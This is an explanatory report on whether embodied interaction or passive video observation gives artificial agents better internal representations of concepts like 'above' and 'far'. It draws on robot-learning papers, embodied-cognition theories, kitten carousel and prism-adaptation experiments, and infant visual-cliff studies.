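# Embodied interaction versus passive observation: does acting on the world give artificial agents better internal representations?

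## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An artificial agent can learn about the physical world through embodied interaction or passive observation. In embodied interaction, the agent moves a real or simulated body and learns from the effects of its movements, whereas in passive observation it learns from recordings, usually of people's activity. Psychologists and philosophers have long disputed whether acting yields some understanding of space that watching cannot. The question also has practical importance for engineers, who have far more video than records of robots at work.

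In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on more than a million hours of internet video. The network learned to predict an encoded version of patches hidden from each clip, and it never moved anything itself. Other machines gather experience by acting. *COOL* (2026) describes a Spot robot that spent 4.5 hours moving around three offices and a kitchen, while its own program determined when it stayed in a room and when it left. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) developed software that lets an existing type of robot arm push, stack and grasp objects for up to eight hours without human supervision. The question is whether a robot that both roamed through rooms and pushed things would form a better internal representation of "above" or "far" than the video network.

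In a photograph of a tiled floor, the distant tiles appear higher in the picture than the near ones, although all the tiles are at the same height. A system that learns from pictures has to learn to distinguish height from distance. A robot gets separate evidence of each, because reaching a far object takes more travel and raising an object takes force against gravity. Theorists of embodied cognition hold that concepts such as up and far come from physical interactions like these. Builders of video models expect a network to pick up the same structure just by learning to predict what comes next.

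### Representations, world models and learners

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) starts from a loop that textbooks on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) have drawn for decades. An agent's actions change the state of the world, which is the complete description of every object, its position and its speed. The agent receives only observations, such as the pixels of a camera frame, not the state itself, and uses them to choose its next action.

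An internal representation is a pattern of activity that encodes something about that state, such as the system's own position, and that the system can use in later computation. A video file does not represent the distance to a wall, even though a clever enough calculation could extract it, because the file has no later computation that could use it. Researchers often look for a representation with a probe, a simple model trained to read a property from a system's internal activity. Assran and colleagues froze their video network and trained a small probe on its output to classify the movement in short clips. The probe was right 77.3% of the time on one standard test.

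A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in which they try out actions before taking them. World Labs now counts the term among the most overloaded in AI. Some writers reserve it for models that take actions into account. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). The broader sense, which also covers models that don't take actions into account, is more useful here because the dispute is about what those models lack.

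A line of probability shows the difference. Write h for everything the model has seen so far, a for the action that somebody takes next, and o′ for the next observation. A model with knowledge of actions learns p(o′ | h, a). A model without it learns only the average over whatever people tend to do:

p(o′ | h) = Σₐ p(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a)

Prediction from video thus mixes how the people in it tend to act, p(a | h), with how the world responds to their actions, p(o′ | h, a). If everyone in the video who approaches a closed door opens it, a model can predict very well that doors will open without separating how doors work from what people do.

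Two more terms describe where the data come from. A passive learner learns from data whose collection it does not influence, while an interactive learner produces its data through its own actions. This distinction is separate from whether a model has information about actions, as V-JEPA 2 shows. After the video stage, Assran and colleagues trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from Droid, a public collection of human demonstrations on robot arms, which included the arm's movements. The resulting model could plan how to pick up and place objects with arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Although its training data included actions, it was still a passive learner because none of those actions were its own.

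### Five ingredients of interaction

"Interaction" is therefore too broad a term. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make several separate criticisms of learning from observation alone: the learner cannot decide which data to acquire next, its representations are not tied to its ability to act, and it struggles to tell causes from correlations. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others, so it is useful to distinguish five ingredients of interaction.

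The most modest ingredient is order in time. A film of a ball rolling behind a sofa and coming out at the other end contains information that is lost when the frames are shuffled. Even a passive learner has this ingredient if it trains on video, but not if it trains only on separate photographs. V-JEPA 2's training data included video and a million still images, each of which Assran and colleagues turned into a clip of sixteen identical frames.

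When a person turns their head left, the room slides right across their view, but they can tell that the room hasn't moved because they know their own action. A machine can get the same information from action labels, which record the action taken between one observation and the next. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) first trained simulated robot arms in a scene with no objects and a fixed camera, so that every change in the picture came from the arm's own motion. They added objects only after the model had formed expectations about its own body. Internet video has no action labels. Zhang and colleagues call action-labelled data the scarcest input to world models, because robot trajectories can't be scraped from the web.

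An intervention is an action that sets a variable from outside, so that its effects can be distinguished from correlation. Someone who only watches people carry boxes will see that large boxes go with slow, careful steps, but may never find out whether size or weight is responsible. They could find out by lifting one large, empty box. In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses informative experiments of this kind, and on a physical robot it learned the masses of dominoes and the force of the wind. A passive learner can also learn from interventions if someone else has performed and recorded them. Ordinary demonstrations are a weaker substitute because the person steering the robot chooses each movement to succeed in the scene at hand, so actions and circumstances vary together.

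The only thing a passive learner lacks by definition is the ability to choose what to do next. This choice mainly affects coverage, meaning how much of the environment's states and transitions the training data contain. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports that in mazes, agents that explored formed internal representations with a clearer spatial layout than agents that sought reward, and attributes the difference to the reward-seekers' limited experience. Yin and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained one video model on six hours of human demonstrations and another of the same kind on six hours of the robot's own play. On clips in which the gripper missed its object, a standard measure of visual error was 0.080 for the model trained on demonstrations and 0.066 for the one trained on play. People who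 demonstrate a task seldom fail at it, so their recordings contain few failures.

That comparison does not show that the learner must do the choosing itself. In Yin and colleagues' system, a separate, ready-made program proposed the tasks without input from the world model. Zarifis and colleagues gave the learner's model more influence by rewarding the arm for movements whose results the model predicted badly. Humans can also choose data for a network without its involvement. When Assran and colleagues filtered one large, disorderly collection of internet video, average performance rose by 1.4 percentage points.

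The last ingredient is a body with its own shape, senses and needs. For a robot arm bolted to a table, "far" may mean "beyond the gripper", a boundary that a robot on wheels does not have. Authors differ over how much of a body an agent needs to count as embodied. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, include avatars on a screen and assistants in a pair of glasses. Current machines mostly lack needs. Dupoux and colleagues list energy level and pain among the signals that could guide when an animal or robot learns and when it does something else. About the closest these systems come to hunger is stopping to recharge, as the Spot robot in *COOL* did.

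The systems above combine the ingredients unevenly:

| System | Order in time | Action labels | Interventions | Choice of data | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assran and colleagues, video stage | Yes | No | Other people's, unlabelled | No | None |
| Assran and colleagues, robot stage | Yes | Yes | Human operators' | No | Robot arm, in recordings |
| Yin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The robot's own | By a separate program | Robot arm |
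| Zarifis and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The agent's own | Guided by the learner's errors | Simulated arm |

The top and bottom rows differ in almost every column, so if the simulated arm did better, we couldn't tell which difference was responsible. More informative experiments change a single column, usually by using a yoked control, which is a learner that receives the same experience as an interactive learner but does not control it.

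### Three strengths of claim

The claim that action matters for learning can mean several things, which *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) sorts by strength. On the contextual reading, movement helps learning, but learning can happen without it. On the enabling reading, movement is causally necessary for the learning. On the constitutive reading, activity is an inextricable part of what the learning is. The psychologist James Gibson held the contextual view. His wife, Eleanor Gibson, who studied how infants develop, leaned towards the enabling view. Enactivists such as Di Paolo hold the constitutive view, and they regard perceiving as a skilled activity rather than the intake of a picture.

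De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher devised the three terms in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (2010) for a debate about how people understand one another. Herschbach argues in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition* that the taxonomy does not draw its distinctions clearly. For experiments on space, the line between contextual and enabling is clear enough to test, but the constitutive claim is harder to test.

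Two well-known animal experiments show how a result can count against one claim but not another. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein placed pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movement carried the other around. The carried kitten, a yoked control, later failed to tell a shallow edge from an apparent drop, while its partner succeeded. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues repeated the experiment but gave some of the kittens that could not walk interesting toy cars to watch, racing on a track. Those kittens learned to see the drop. Walk and colleagues concluded that the carried kittens of 1963 had probably paid too little attention to their surroundings.

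If they were right, the enabling claim about walking is false, since kittens learned without it. The contextual claim could still be true, because walking may well keep an ordinary kitten alert. A constitutive claim about walking would also be false, because a process can't occur without one of its parts. However, enactivists usually speak of self-generated activity in general, and Bermejo and colleagues point out that the kittens watching the cars moved their heads a great deal. Under this broader definition of activity, the experiment doesn't refute any of the three claims.

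Bermejo and colleagues conclude that active and passive are matters of degree. They distinguish who starts a movement, who controls it while it is under way, and who monitors it, and they note that a person whose arm an experimenter moves may be following the movement closely or hardly noticing it. Machines are easier to keep passive, since a program that trains on a fixed set of files cannot change what data it receives. One passive learner with a usable representation of distance would refute the enabling claim for distance, but finding one without it proves much less, because a network that fails after a thousand hours of video might succeed after a million. If knowing what "far" means consists partly in being able to go there, no probe of a video model could show that the model has all of that knowledge. Evidence alone cannot decide whether knowing includes that ability, because the answer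 depends on what one counts as knowledge.

### Who disagrees today

Few of the people in this debate argue for observation alone or action alone. LeCun comes closest to favoring observation. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he argued at a July 2026 conference that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. Yet he also wants world models to predict the results of an agent's actions, and with Dupoux and Malik he proposes an architecture that switches between learning by observation and learning by action. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton emphasize interaction and think its absence limits what current models can learn. Yin and colleagues attribute the problems with today's robot world models to poor coverage, which play can improve. The enactivists disagree most with the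 builders of video models, since on the constitutive view more footage would not supply what is missing.

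## What theories of embodied cognition claim about up, down and distance

Embodied cognition is a family of theories according to which a creature's body shapes its concepts as well as supplying data for them. The theories arose largely in opposition to the idea that the mind is like a computer program that could run equally well in any body or none. Proponents disagree about how much of a body a mind needs. Some think a pair of eyes would be enough to form a concept such as "above", while others think it takes a living creature with something at stake.

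### Up and far as products of bodily experience

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people understand most abstract things through metaphors, as when they talk of spending time. A metaphor explains one thing in terms of another, so people must understand some concepts without one. Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, count up-down and near-far among the concepts that "emerge directly from our experience". People stand upright under gravity, and almost every movement they make changes their up-down orientation, preserves it or has to take it into account. Three coordinates can locate any point in space without any direction counting as up, so geometry alone would not give people the concept.

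In *The Embodied Mind*, a chapter of *Philosophy in the Flesh*, Lakoff and Johnson (1999) describe spatial concepts as built from image schemas, which are simple patterns that recur across many experiences, whether of seeing, hearing or moving. The source-path-goal schema consists of something that moves, a starting point, a route and a destination. It implies that a traveler on a direct route to a place keeps getting closer to it, and that if two travelers are on that route, the one ahead is farther from the start. Near-far and vertical orientation are also image schemas.

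"We do not see nearness and farness," they write. People see a tree where it is and then judge it to be near or far from a landmark, such as a house. The body's role is clearest in the concepts of front and back. The front of a television is the side people face when they use it, and the front of a car points the way it normally moves. A tree has no inherent front, so English speakers treat the side facing them as its front, while speakers of Hausa, a West African language, treat the far side as its front. Stationary, spherical beings that perceived equally well in all directions would have no concept of front or back.

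The strength of this claim varies between texts. Gibbs and Colston (1995) write that image schemas derive from perceptual and motor processes but are not themselves sensorimotor processes. This is an enabling claim, since movement may be needed to build the schema for "up" but is not needed once the schema exists. *The Embodied Mind* instead describes an embodied concept as a neural structure that is part of the brain's sensorimotor system or makes use of it. This is a constitutive claim, although either perception or movement might satisfy it.

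The evidence in the chapter favors perception. Lakoff and Johnson had no strong evidence from brain scans, so they pointed to computer models as an "existence proof" that one mechanism could serve both perception and concepts. Terry Regier had built a neural network that received simulated retinal images of geometric figures, each with a correct description in some language. It learned to label new arrangements, both static ("on") and moving ("onto"). Regier gave the network structures found in the human visual system, including groups of orientation-sensitive cells, which he expected to matter for concepts like "above".

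The network as described doesn't move or act, so it was a passive learner. Regier supplied the body's contribution by building a human-like visual system into it. Today's networks can get a vertical direction from human bodies in a similar way, through photographs, because people usually hold their cameras upright and gravity therefore points to the bottom of most pictures. Lakoff and Johnson also describe a model by David Bailey that uses motor control, but it learned verbs such as "grasp" and "pull". Together the two models suggest that a learner needs motor control to learn words about acting, while vision is enough for words about where things are.

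### Concepts as re-enacted perception

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999) bases concepts entirely on perception. His example is a person who sees a balloon above a cloud. Attention selects the two regions of space that the objects occupy and filters out the objects, so memory keeps only the arrangement of one region over the other. After many such experiences, the person has what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can produce any number of instances of "above" with different gaps and offsets between the regions. To think of a balloon above a jet, the person runs the simulator and fills in the two regions. "Below" uses the same arrangement with attention distributed differently.

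These perceptual symbols differ from the symbols of a computer program, which Barsalou calls amodal because their form is unrelated to the perceptions that produced them. Turning the written word "cup" on its side doesn't make it mean a fallen cup, but tilting a perceptual symbol of a cup makes it represent a tilted cup. Simulators can also combine the ideas of snow and a ball into the idea of a snowball, which photographs of the two can't do.

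Nobody moves in Barsalou's balloon example. Perceptual symbols can come from the feeling of one's own body, so the concept of lifting involves action, and a person's concept of "far" may well include the feeling of tired legs. But attending to a scene is enough to learn "above". The theory treats perception as constitutive of concepts and action as at most contextual. Action might still help a learner know where to direct its attention, which Barsalou doesn't explain. If Walk and colleagues were right, the carried kittens' problem was that they didn't know where to direct theirs.

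Barsalou thought a computer could have perceptual symbols if it selected part of the state of a sensor, such as a camera, stored it and later recreated it in the same sensor. Its concepts would be distinctly nonhuman because its senses are. It is debatable whether today's video networks qualify. He classed the inner layers of many neural networks as amodal because training starts from random values, which makes the resulting code arbitrary. But he made an exception for networks that use the same connections to perceive and to think. V-JEPA 2 arguably comes close to this exception because it makes its predictions in the same learned code it uses for perception.

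In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known statement of what goes wrong without perception, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up one word after another without learning what any of them means. A program that defines "far" as "not near" and "near" as "not far" is in the same position. Harnad proposed tying the most basic symbols to categories that the system learns to recognize in its sensory input. The system could then learn other symbols from descriptions. For example, if it could recognize horses and stripes, it could learn "zebra" as a horse with stripes.

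Barsalou replied that if perceptual memories give every symbol its meaning, the separate symbols seem redundant. This dispute is about the format of thought, and in both theories a learner needs sensory contact with things that are above other things to acquire the concept "above". Labeled photographs could provide that contact, and video would also show things rising and falling.

### Perceiving as something an agent does

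In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued that sensory contact is not enough even for seeing. In their view, perception is something an organism does, and it depends on mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory input changes when the perceiver moves. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, give examples from several senses. Turning the head changes the timing and loudness of a sound at each ear, which shows where the sound comes from, and a person has to slide a fingertip over cloth to feel how fine the weave is.

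Distance fits this theory well. When a person steps sideways, a nearby lamppost sweeps across their view while a distant hill hardly shifts. On O'Regan and Noë's account, seeing the hill as far away is largely a matter of knowing how to deal with such differences. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had already based an account of space on relations between movement and sensation. A film shot from a train window also shows near things shifting more than far ones, but viewers can't tell from it which changes come from their own movement. The theory therefore requires order in time, knowledge of one's own actions and a body that determines which movements are possible.

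It's less clear that the perceiver must have learned the contingencies by acting. Rafiee and Sutton list world models among the frameworks that capture part of the link between action and perception, because they let an agent anticipate how its input will change as it acts. The robot model of Assran and colleagues learned to predict such changes before it had controlled an arm. Noë's strongest claim, that perceiving is an exercise of skill, is about what a perceiver does while perceiving. A network that never moves anything would not meet this condition, but one that learned from other people's recordings and then controlled a robot might.

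The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enactive" in 1991, in a book also called *The Embodied Mind*. They argued that a creature brings forth a meaningful world through its own activity, rather than representing a ready-made one. Later enactivists, including Di Paolo, emphasized autonomy. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so its actions can succeed or fail by its own standard, and it perceives things in terms of what they mean for its survival. For a thirsty animal, water is far away if the walk could harm it more than the drink would help. This account requires all five ingredients of interaction, including a body with needs, and its claim is constitutive.

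Enactivists also reject the usual framing of this report's question. As Rafiee and Sutton explain, enactivists judge perception by how skillfully an agent deals with its environment, not by how faithfully the agent represents it. They often quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that "the world is its own best model". They would test a network's grasp of distance by checking whether it can cope when the distance changes.

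A system that only watches can thus meet the conditions of Barsalou and Harnad, but not those of O'Regan and Noë or the enactivists:

| Theory | Ingredients needed for "above" or "far" | Strength of the claim about acting |
|---|---|---|
| Lakoff and Johnson | Order in time, one's own movements, a body under gravity | Enabling; in some passages constitutive |
| Barsalou | Suitable senses; order in time only for motion | Contextual at most |
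| Harnad | Suitable senses; order in time only for motion | Contextual at most |
| O'Regan and Noë | Order in time, knowledge of one's own actions, a body | Constitutive |
| Enactivists | All five, including a body with needs | Constitutive |

### Whether the motor system does any of the work

When people read a word such as "kick", brain scans often show activity in the areas that control the leg. Supporters of embodied cognition take this as evidence that the motor system is part of the concept. In 2008 the psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza raised what became the main objection, which is that people might understand the word through an abstract concept, and activity might then spread to connected motor areas. Similarly, a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings salivates at the sound, but it doesn't recognize the bell by salivating. Mahon and Caramazza also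 pointed to patients with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, some of whom can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name it and explain what it is for.

One reply draws on findings, which Barsalou had cited, that damage to the visual system disrupts people's knowledge of things they know mainly by sight, such as birds. Where patients seemed to have lost a concept but kept the perception, he suspected that more careful tests would find problems with both. The findings support his theory, but they concern vision and don't show that concepts need action.

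A more direct reply is to disturb the motor system and measure the effect, as Friedemann Pulvermüller and colleagues did in 2005 with magnetic pulses to the brain. Pulses over the area that controls the arm led people to recognize words for arm actions faster than words for leg actions, and pulses over the leg area had the opposite effect. The motor system can therefore influence how people process words, but a small change in speed does not show that they would lose the concept without it. *The Embodied Mind* argues from evolution instead. It holds that brains tend to reuse what they have, so it would be odd for them to build a second system for reasoning about space when vision already handles space. This argument makes reuse plausible but does not show that it happens.

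Mahon and Caramazza proposed that sensory and motor information enriches a concept's abstract core, which amounts to a contextual claim. Their patients are evidence against a constitutive claim about skilled movement, at least for tools. They are much weaker evidence against an enabling claim, because they had used hammers for years before they fell ill. People born without limbs are a better test of the enabling claim. The objection also has less force against O'Regan and Noë's theory, which concerns perceiving and doesn't depend on motor activity while someone reads a word.

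### The problem of abstract concepts

A theory that derives concepts from the body also has to explain concepts with no obvious location or shape. Lakoff and Johnson explain them through metaphors, each with its own basis in experience. "More is up" (prices rise) comes from seeing the level go up when someone adds to a pile. "Happy is up" comes from the erect posture that goes with good spirits, and "control is up" comes from fights in which the winner ends up on top. A passive learner could find the link between quantity and height in ordinary video. The link between mood and posture would be harder to find, because a camera records the posture but not the mood. One metaphor is seldom enough to explain a concept. People talk about ideas as plants, food, money and cutting tools, for example, and these metaphors are partly inconsistent with one another.

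Barsalou objects that metaphor can't be the foundation of abstract concepts. Someone who knew only that anger is like hot liquid bursting from a container would hardly know what anger is, and would need some direct knowledge of anger to see how the comparison applied. On his account, people build the concept from the events that typically make up anger: something blocks a goal, strong feelings follow, and the person may want revenge. This relies heavily on introspection, and he thinks perceptual symbols could not represent abstract concepts without it. A video network has no obvious equivalent of introspection. Even on Barsalou's theory, then, such a network might have a proper concept of "above" but lack one of anger, and its inability to move would not be the reason.

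### The case against current AI systems

Two position papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI. Rafiee and Sutton think that most AI systems lack experience (in the sense of continual interaction), a close link between action and perception, autonomy and embodiment. They borrow an example from Goddu, Noë and Thompson about a system that has learned to predict traffic lights. It can predict that red follows yellow, but it has learned nothing that would help if the light breaks or someone needs to stop the traffic. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that it is a different kind of system from one that can intervene.

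The example is more convincing about prediction from limited data than about passive learning in general, because the imagined system has seen only lights that work. Recordings of people pressing crossing buttons and repairing broken signals might teach a passive learner what changes the light, though it could not test actions that nobody had recorded.

Rafiee and Sutton view reinforcement learning more favorably, because its agents gather their own data and judge actions by their later consequences. But they object that humans usually write the reward function, so the agent's standard of success is not its own, and that engineers tend to treat the body as an implementation detail. The paper reports no experiment, and they acknowledge that they haven't made their concepts testable. They also leave open whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied, and whether self-maintenance in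 a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its skills.

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) object that many robot models start from a language model and add vision and action later. Children do the reverse, and have usually handled things that break before they learn the word "fragile". Pezzulo and colleagues describe five kinds of brain circuit that support this sort of learning, which serve navigation, the perception of possible actions, exploration, the regulation of the body and the ability to tell one's own effects from outside events. They also point out that distance, for an animal, is partly a matter of what it can do. As a lion approaches a gazelle, the gazelle comes within reach and loses ways to escape. The researchers argue that current AI largely lacks the spontaneous internal activity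 that animals bring to learning, as well as self-directed experience and needs that give it goals.

Pezzulo and colleagues' own account of navigation complicates the case for action. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about, help it keep track of where it is. Because grid-cell activity can appear before a young animal has navigated at all, they infer that the system is largely preconfigured and that action then calibrates it to the world. If so, animals may inherit much of their basic layout of space rather than learn it by moving, and it is less obvious that a machine would have to learn it that way.

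The paper's only data analysis is an illustration based on an earlier recording of 109 neurons in a roundworm. The worm was held still, but a model recovered patterns in its neural activity that corresponded to seven states of movement, such as moving forward or turning. This result fits the idea of preconfigured circuits but doesn't compare active with passive learning. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that the two may turn out to "converge toward similar representations of certain domains, such as space", and that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential.

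## Evidence from animals and people whose movement was restricted

Researchers can test directly whether a creature needs movement to learn about space by preventing the movement and seeing what it fails to learn. They have done this with kittens for weeks at a time. With people, they have had to rely on short laboratory sessions, differences in when babies begin to crawl, and conditions present from birth.

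### The kitten carousel

In their 1963 carousel experiment, Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. They kept eight pairs in darkness from birth until one kitten in the pair was big enough to pull the apparatus, at 8 to 12 weeks. The other two pairs had spent some hours a day in the light, but in holders that stopped them from walking. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls.

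A pivoting beam connected the two kittens. One walked in a harness, while the other rode in a small gondola at the far end. Whenever the walking kitten turned or went around the drum, a linkage gave the gondola the same movement. The stripes looked much the same from every position, so both kittens saw nearly the same changing scene. The carried kitten could turn its head and move its legs, but its leg movements did not affect where it went.

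Held and Hein then tested how the kittens responded to what they saw. They lowered each kitten toward the edge of a table to see if it stretched out its front paws before touching the surface, as a normal kitten does. They moved an object quickly toward its face to see if it blinked. They also put it on a visual cliff, a bridge between two sheets of glass, one with a patterned surface just underneath and the other with the same pattern far below.

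The walking kittens began to place their paws correctly after an average of about 30 hours in the carousel, with a range of 9 to 63. The youngest were eight weeks old when they started, which some later accounts misreport as the time spent in the carousel. On the cliff, every walking kitten stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve trials. The carried kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one, and they failed the paw-placement and blink tests. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they weren't blind. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, they passed the tests.

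This quick recovery suggests that the carried kittens had already developed much of the vision they needed and mainly lacked a link between what they saw and how to move their legs. All three tests measure a movement, so a kitten that saw the drop but had not learned to step away from it would fail just like one that did not see it.

In a 1970 follow-up, Hein, Held and a colleague first let carried kittens take the walking role for a few hours a day. These kittens needed more hours to learn to stretch out their legs toward a surface than kittens that had always walked, so being carried had done some harm. A plausible reason is that a kitten whose view changes regardless of what its legs do learns to ignore vision when it moves.

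In another experiment, each kitten alternated between walking with only one eye open and riding with only the other open. When it later used the eye that had been open during walking, it stretched out its legs and avoided the deep side of the cliff. When it used the other eye, it failed both tests. This rules out the possibility that carried kittens become too inhibited to respond to anything they see.

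The researchers also tested reaching separately from walking. Kittens that had never seen their own paws could use vision to walk around normally, but when they extended a leg toward a surface, they couldn't aim it. Kittens that had seen their paws with only one eye could aim them only when using that eye. If kittens learned a single representation of distance for all their movements, the skill should have transferred between eyes and from walking to reaching. However, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in 1965 that alternately covering a kitten's eyes destroys much of the brain wiring that combines signals from the two eyes. That damage may explain some of the failure to transfer between eyes.

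Hein later proposed that the skills build on one another. In his account, eye movements come first and guide the head, walking then gives the kitten a map of space centered on its body, and reaching depends on locating the paw within that map. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that kittens whose eyes they had surgically immobilized did not acquire visually guided behavior even though they could walk. If so, walking isn't enough to acquire that behavior, and the carried kittens of 1963 were only partly passive, because they could move their eyes.

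### Whether the carried kittens were paying attention

In 1988, Walk and colleagues found that kittens could learn to see a drop without walking if they had toy cars to watch. These kittens distinguished the deep side of a visual cliff from the shallow side, and so did kittens that could drive a go-cart through their surroundings by lifting their heads to close a switch. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not.

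The go-cart kittens controlled their own travel, so Held's theory and an explanation based on attention fit their success about equally well. The kittens that watched cars are harder to explain with Held's theory, because their actions didn't move them through space. However, following the cars with their heads and eyes may have taught them how near and far objects shift in their view.

Inattention explains the one-eye experiment less easily, because a generally inattentive kitten should have failed whichever eye it used. The kitten could have been inattentive only during the rides, but then its attention would depend on whether it was acting.

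### Adults who see through prisms

Held's theory came from experiments on human adults. In 1958 he and Hein asked people to mark the apparent corners of a square with a pencil, then had them look at one of their hands through a prism that shifted the view sideways. Some people moved the hand themselves, some let an experimenter move it, and some kept it still. When they marked the corners again, only those who had moved the hand themselves had begun to correct for the shift.

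Held attributed this to the commands that the brain sends to the muscles. Someone who moves their own hand can pair each command with the view that follows. Through a prism the usual pairs no longer hold, so the brain learns new ones. When an experimenter moves the hand instead, the person sees the same views but has no commands to pair with them. In machine learning terms, only the person who moves their own hand has action labels for what they see.

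Held and Bossom found the same pattern for whole-body movement in 1961. People wearing prisms corrected their sense of direction if they walked around, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. When Held and Mikaelian later let people drive the wheelchair themselves, the drivers still didn't adapt. They chose where to go and knew what they were doing, so neither choice nor knowledge of one's own actions was enough. Held and Mikaelian concluded that the feedback has to come from the behavior that needs correcting, in this case walking. Enactivists predict that the drivers would have adapted with more practice, and that experienced wheelchair users would adapt sooner.

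Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. At least seven studies between 1964 and 1979 found no significant difference between active and passive movement. In 1966, Kravitz and Wallach got people to adapt by vibrating a stationary arm. They and others argued that adaptation depends on the mismatch between where people see the hand and where they feel it. A passive hand also produces that mismatch, though people may notice it less. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field thought that self-produced movement helps adaptation but isn't necessary for it. Irving Rock had already written that movement matters "only because it allows for certain kinds of information to be registered".

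The prism experiments are also limited evidence about how anyone first learns about space, because the participants already had decades of spatial experience and a few minutes behind a prism only recalibrated what they knew.

In 2003, Mark Wexler showed people patterns of visual motion that could come from more than one arrangement in depth. The same pattern reached the eye in each condition, but people saw one arrangement when they moved their own heads and another when an experimenter moved them or when they pushed their own wheelchair by hand. Commands to the muscles therefore help adults choose between interpretations when the image fits more than one.

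### Crawling and the fear of heights

Eleanor Gibson and Walk built the visual cliff to test whether babies see depth. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* describes how they placed 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months on the central board and had their mothers call them from each side. All 27 who left the board crawled onto the shallow side at least once, and only three crawled onto the deep side. Because every baby could already crawl, the test couldn't show whether crawling had taught them to see the drop.

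*The "Visual Cliff"* (Scientific American, 1960) reported that all the species tested by then seemed to avoid a sharp drop "as soon as they can move about". Chicks did so within a day of hatching. Rats that Gibson and Walk had raised in darkness avoided the deep side as soon as they came into the light, but dark-raised kittens at first did not. Rats can evidently see a drop without having practiced moving in the light, so the carousel result may not extend far beyond cats.

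Human babies start to perceive depth well before they crawl. They respond to depth cues from motion at about two months, to the small differences between the two eyes' images at about four months, and to the cues in flat pictures by about seven months. In 1970 Joseph Campos and colleagues placed babies of around two months on both sides of the visual cliff. The babies' hearts slowed more on the deep side, so they could tell the sides apart, but a slowing heart usually indicates interest rather than fear.

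Babies who can't yet move around on their own can also distinguish their own motion from an object's. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) moved 16-week-olds past objects. When a stationary object shifted in the babies' view only because they were moving, they paid it no more attention than a still display. When the object moved with them and so stayed in the same place in their view, they watched it more, as they would a moving object. The babies hadn't caused their own motion, but they could have sensed it through the balance organs in their inner ears. To make this distinction, a learner apparently needs to know how it is moving but doesn't need to have caused the movement.

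Wariness of heights develops later and depends more on experience of moving around. Campos, Bennett Bertenthal and colleagues found that babies who had been crawling for about six weeks avoided the deep side more often than babies who had just started, regardless of the age at which they started. Babies who couldn't crawl but had used wheeled walkers also had a faster heartbeat when an experimenter lowered them toward the deep side.

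Parents who provide a walker may differ from other parents, so in 2013 Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues randomly assigned some babies to drive a small motorized cart with a joystick and others to go without. The drivers' hearts sped up over the deep side, while the other babies' did not. The drivers had never crawled, which suggests that directing one's own travel matters more than using one's limbs. Campos and colleagues think that babies who steer themselves learn to balance using the motion of surfaces at the edge of their view. At a drop, this visual motion weakens while the babies still feel themselves moving, and the conflict unsettles them.

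Karen Adolph's studies suggest that babies learn which drops are safe separately for crawling and walking, rather than learning a general fear of heights. In a 2013 experiment she ran with Kari Kretch, one-year-olds who were experienced crawlers refused to crawl over a high drop, but babies of the same age who had just started walking stepped over the edge, where an experimenter caught them. Many of these new walkers had spent months crawling, and they could presumably see the drop as well as the crawlers could, but they hadn't learned that it was unsafe to walk over.

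### People born without limbs

If understanding hand actions requires a history of performing them, people born without hands should understand them poorly. Patients who lose a skill late in life cannot test this enabling claim, because they already have that history. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested the theory that people recognize an action by unconsciously imitating it. They showed five people born without upper limbs short clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar, lengthening the clips step by step until the viewer named the action. All five did as well as people with arms.

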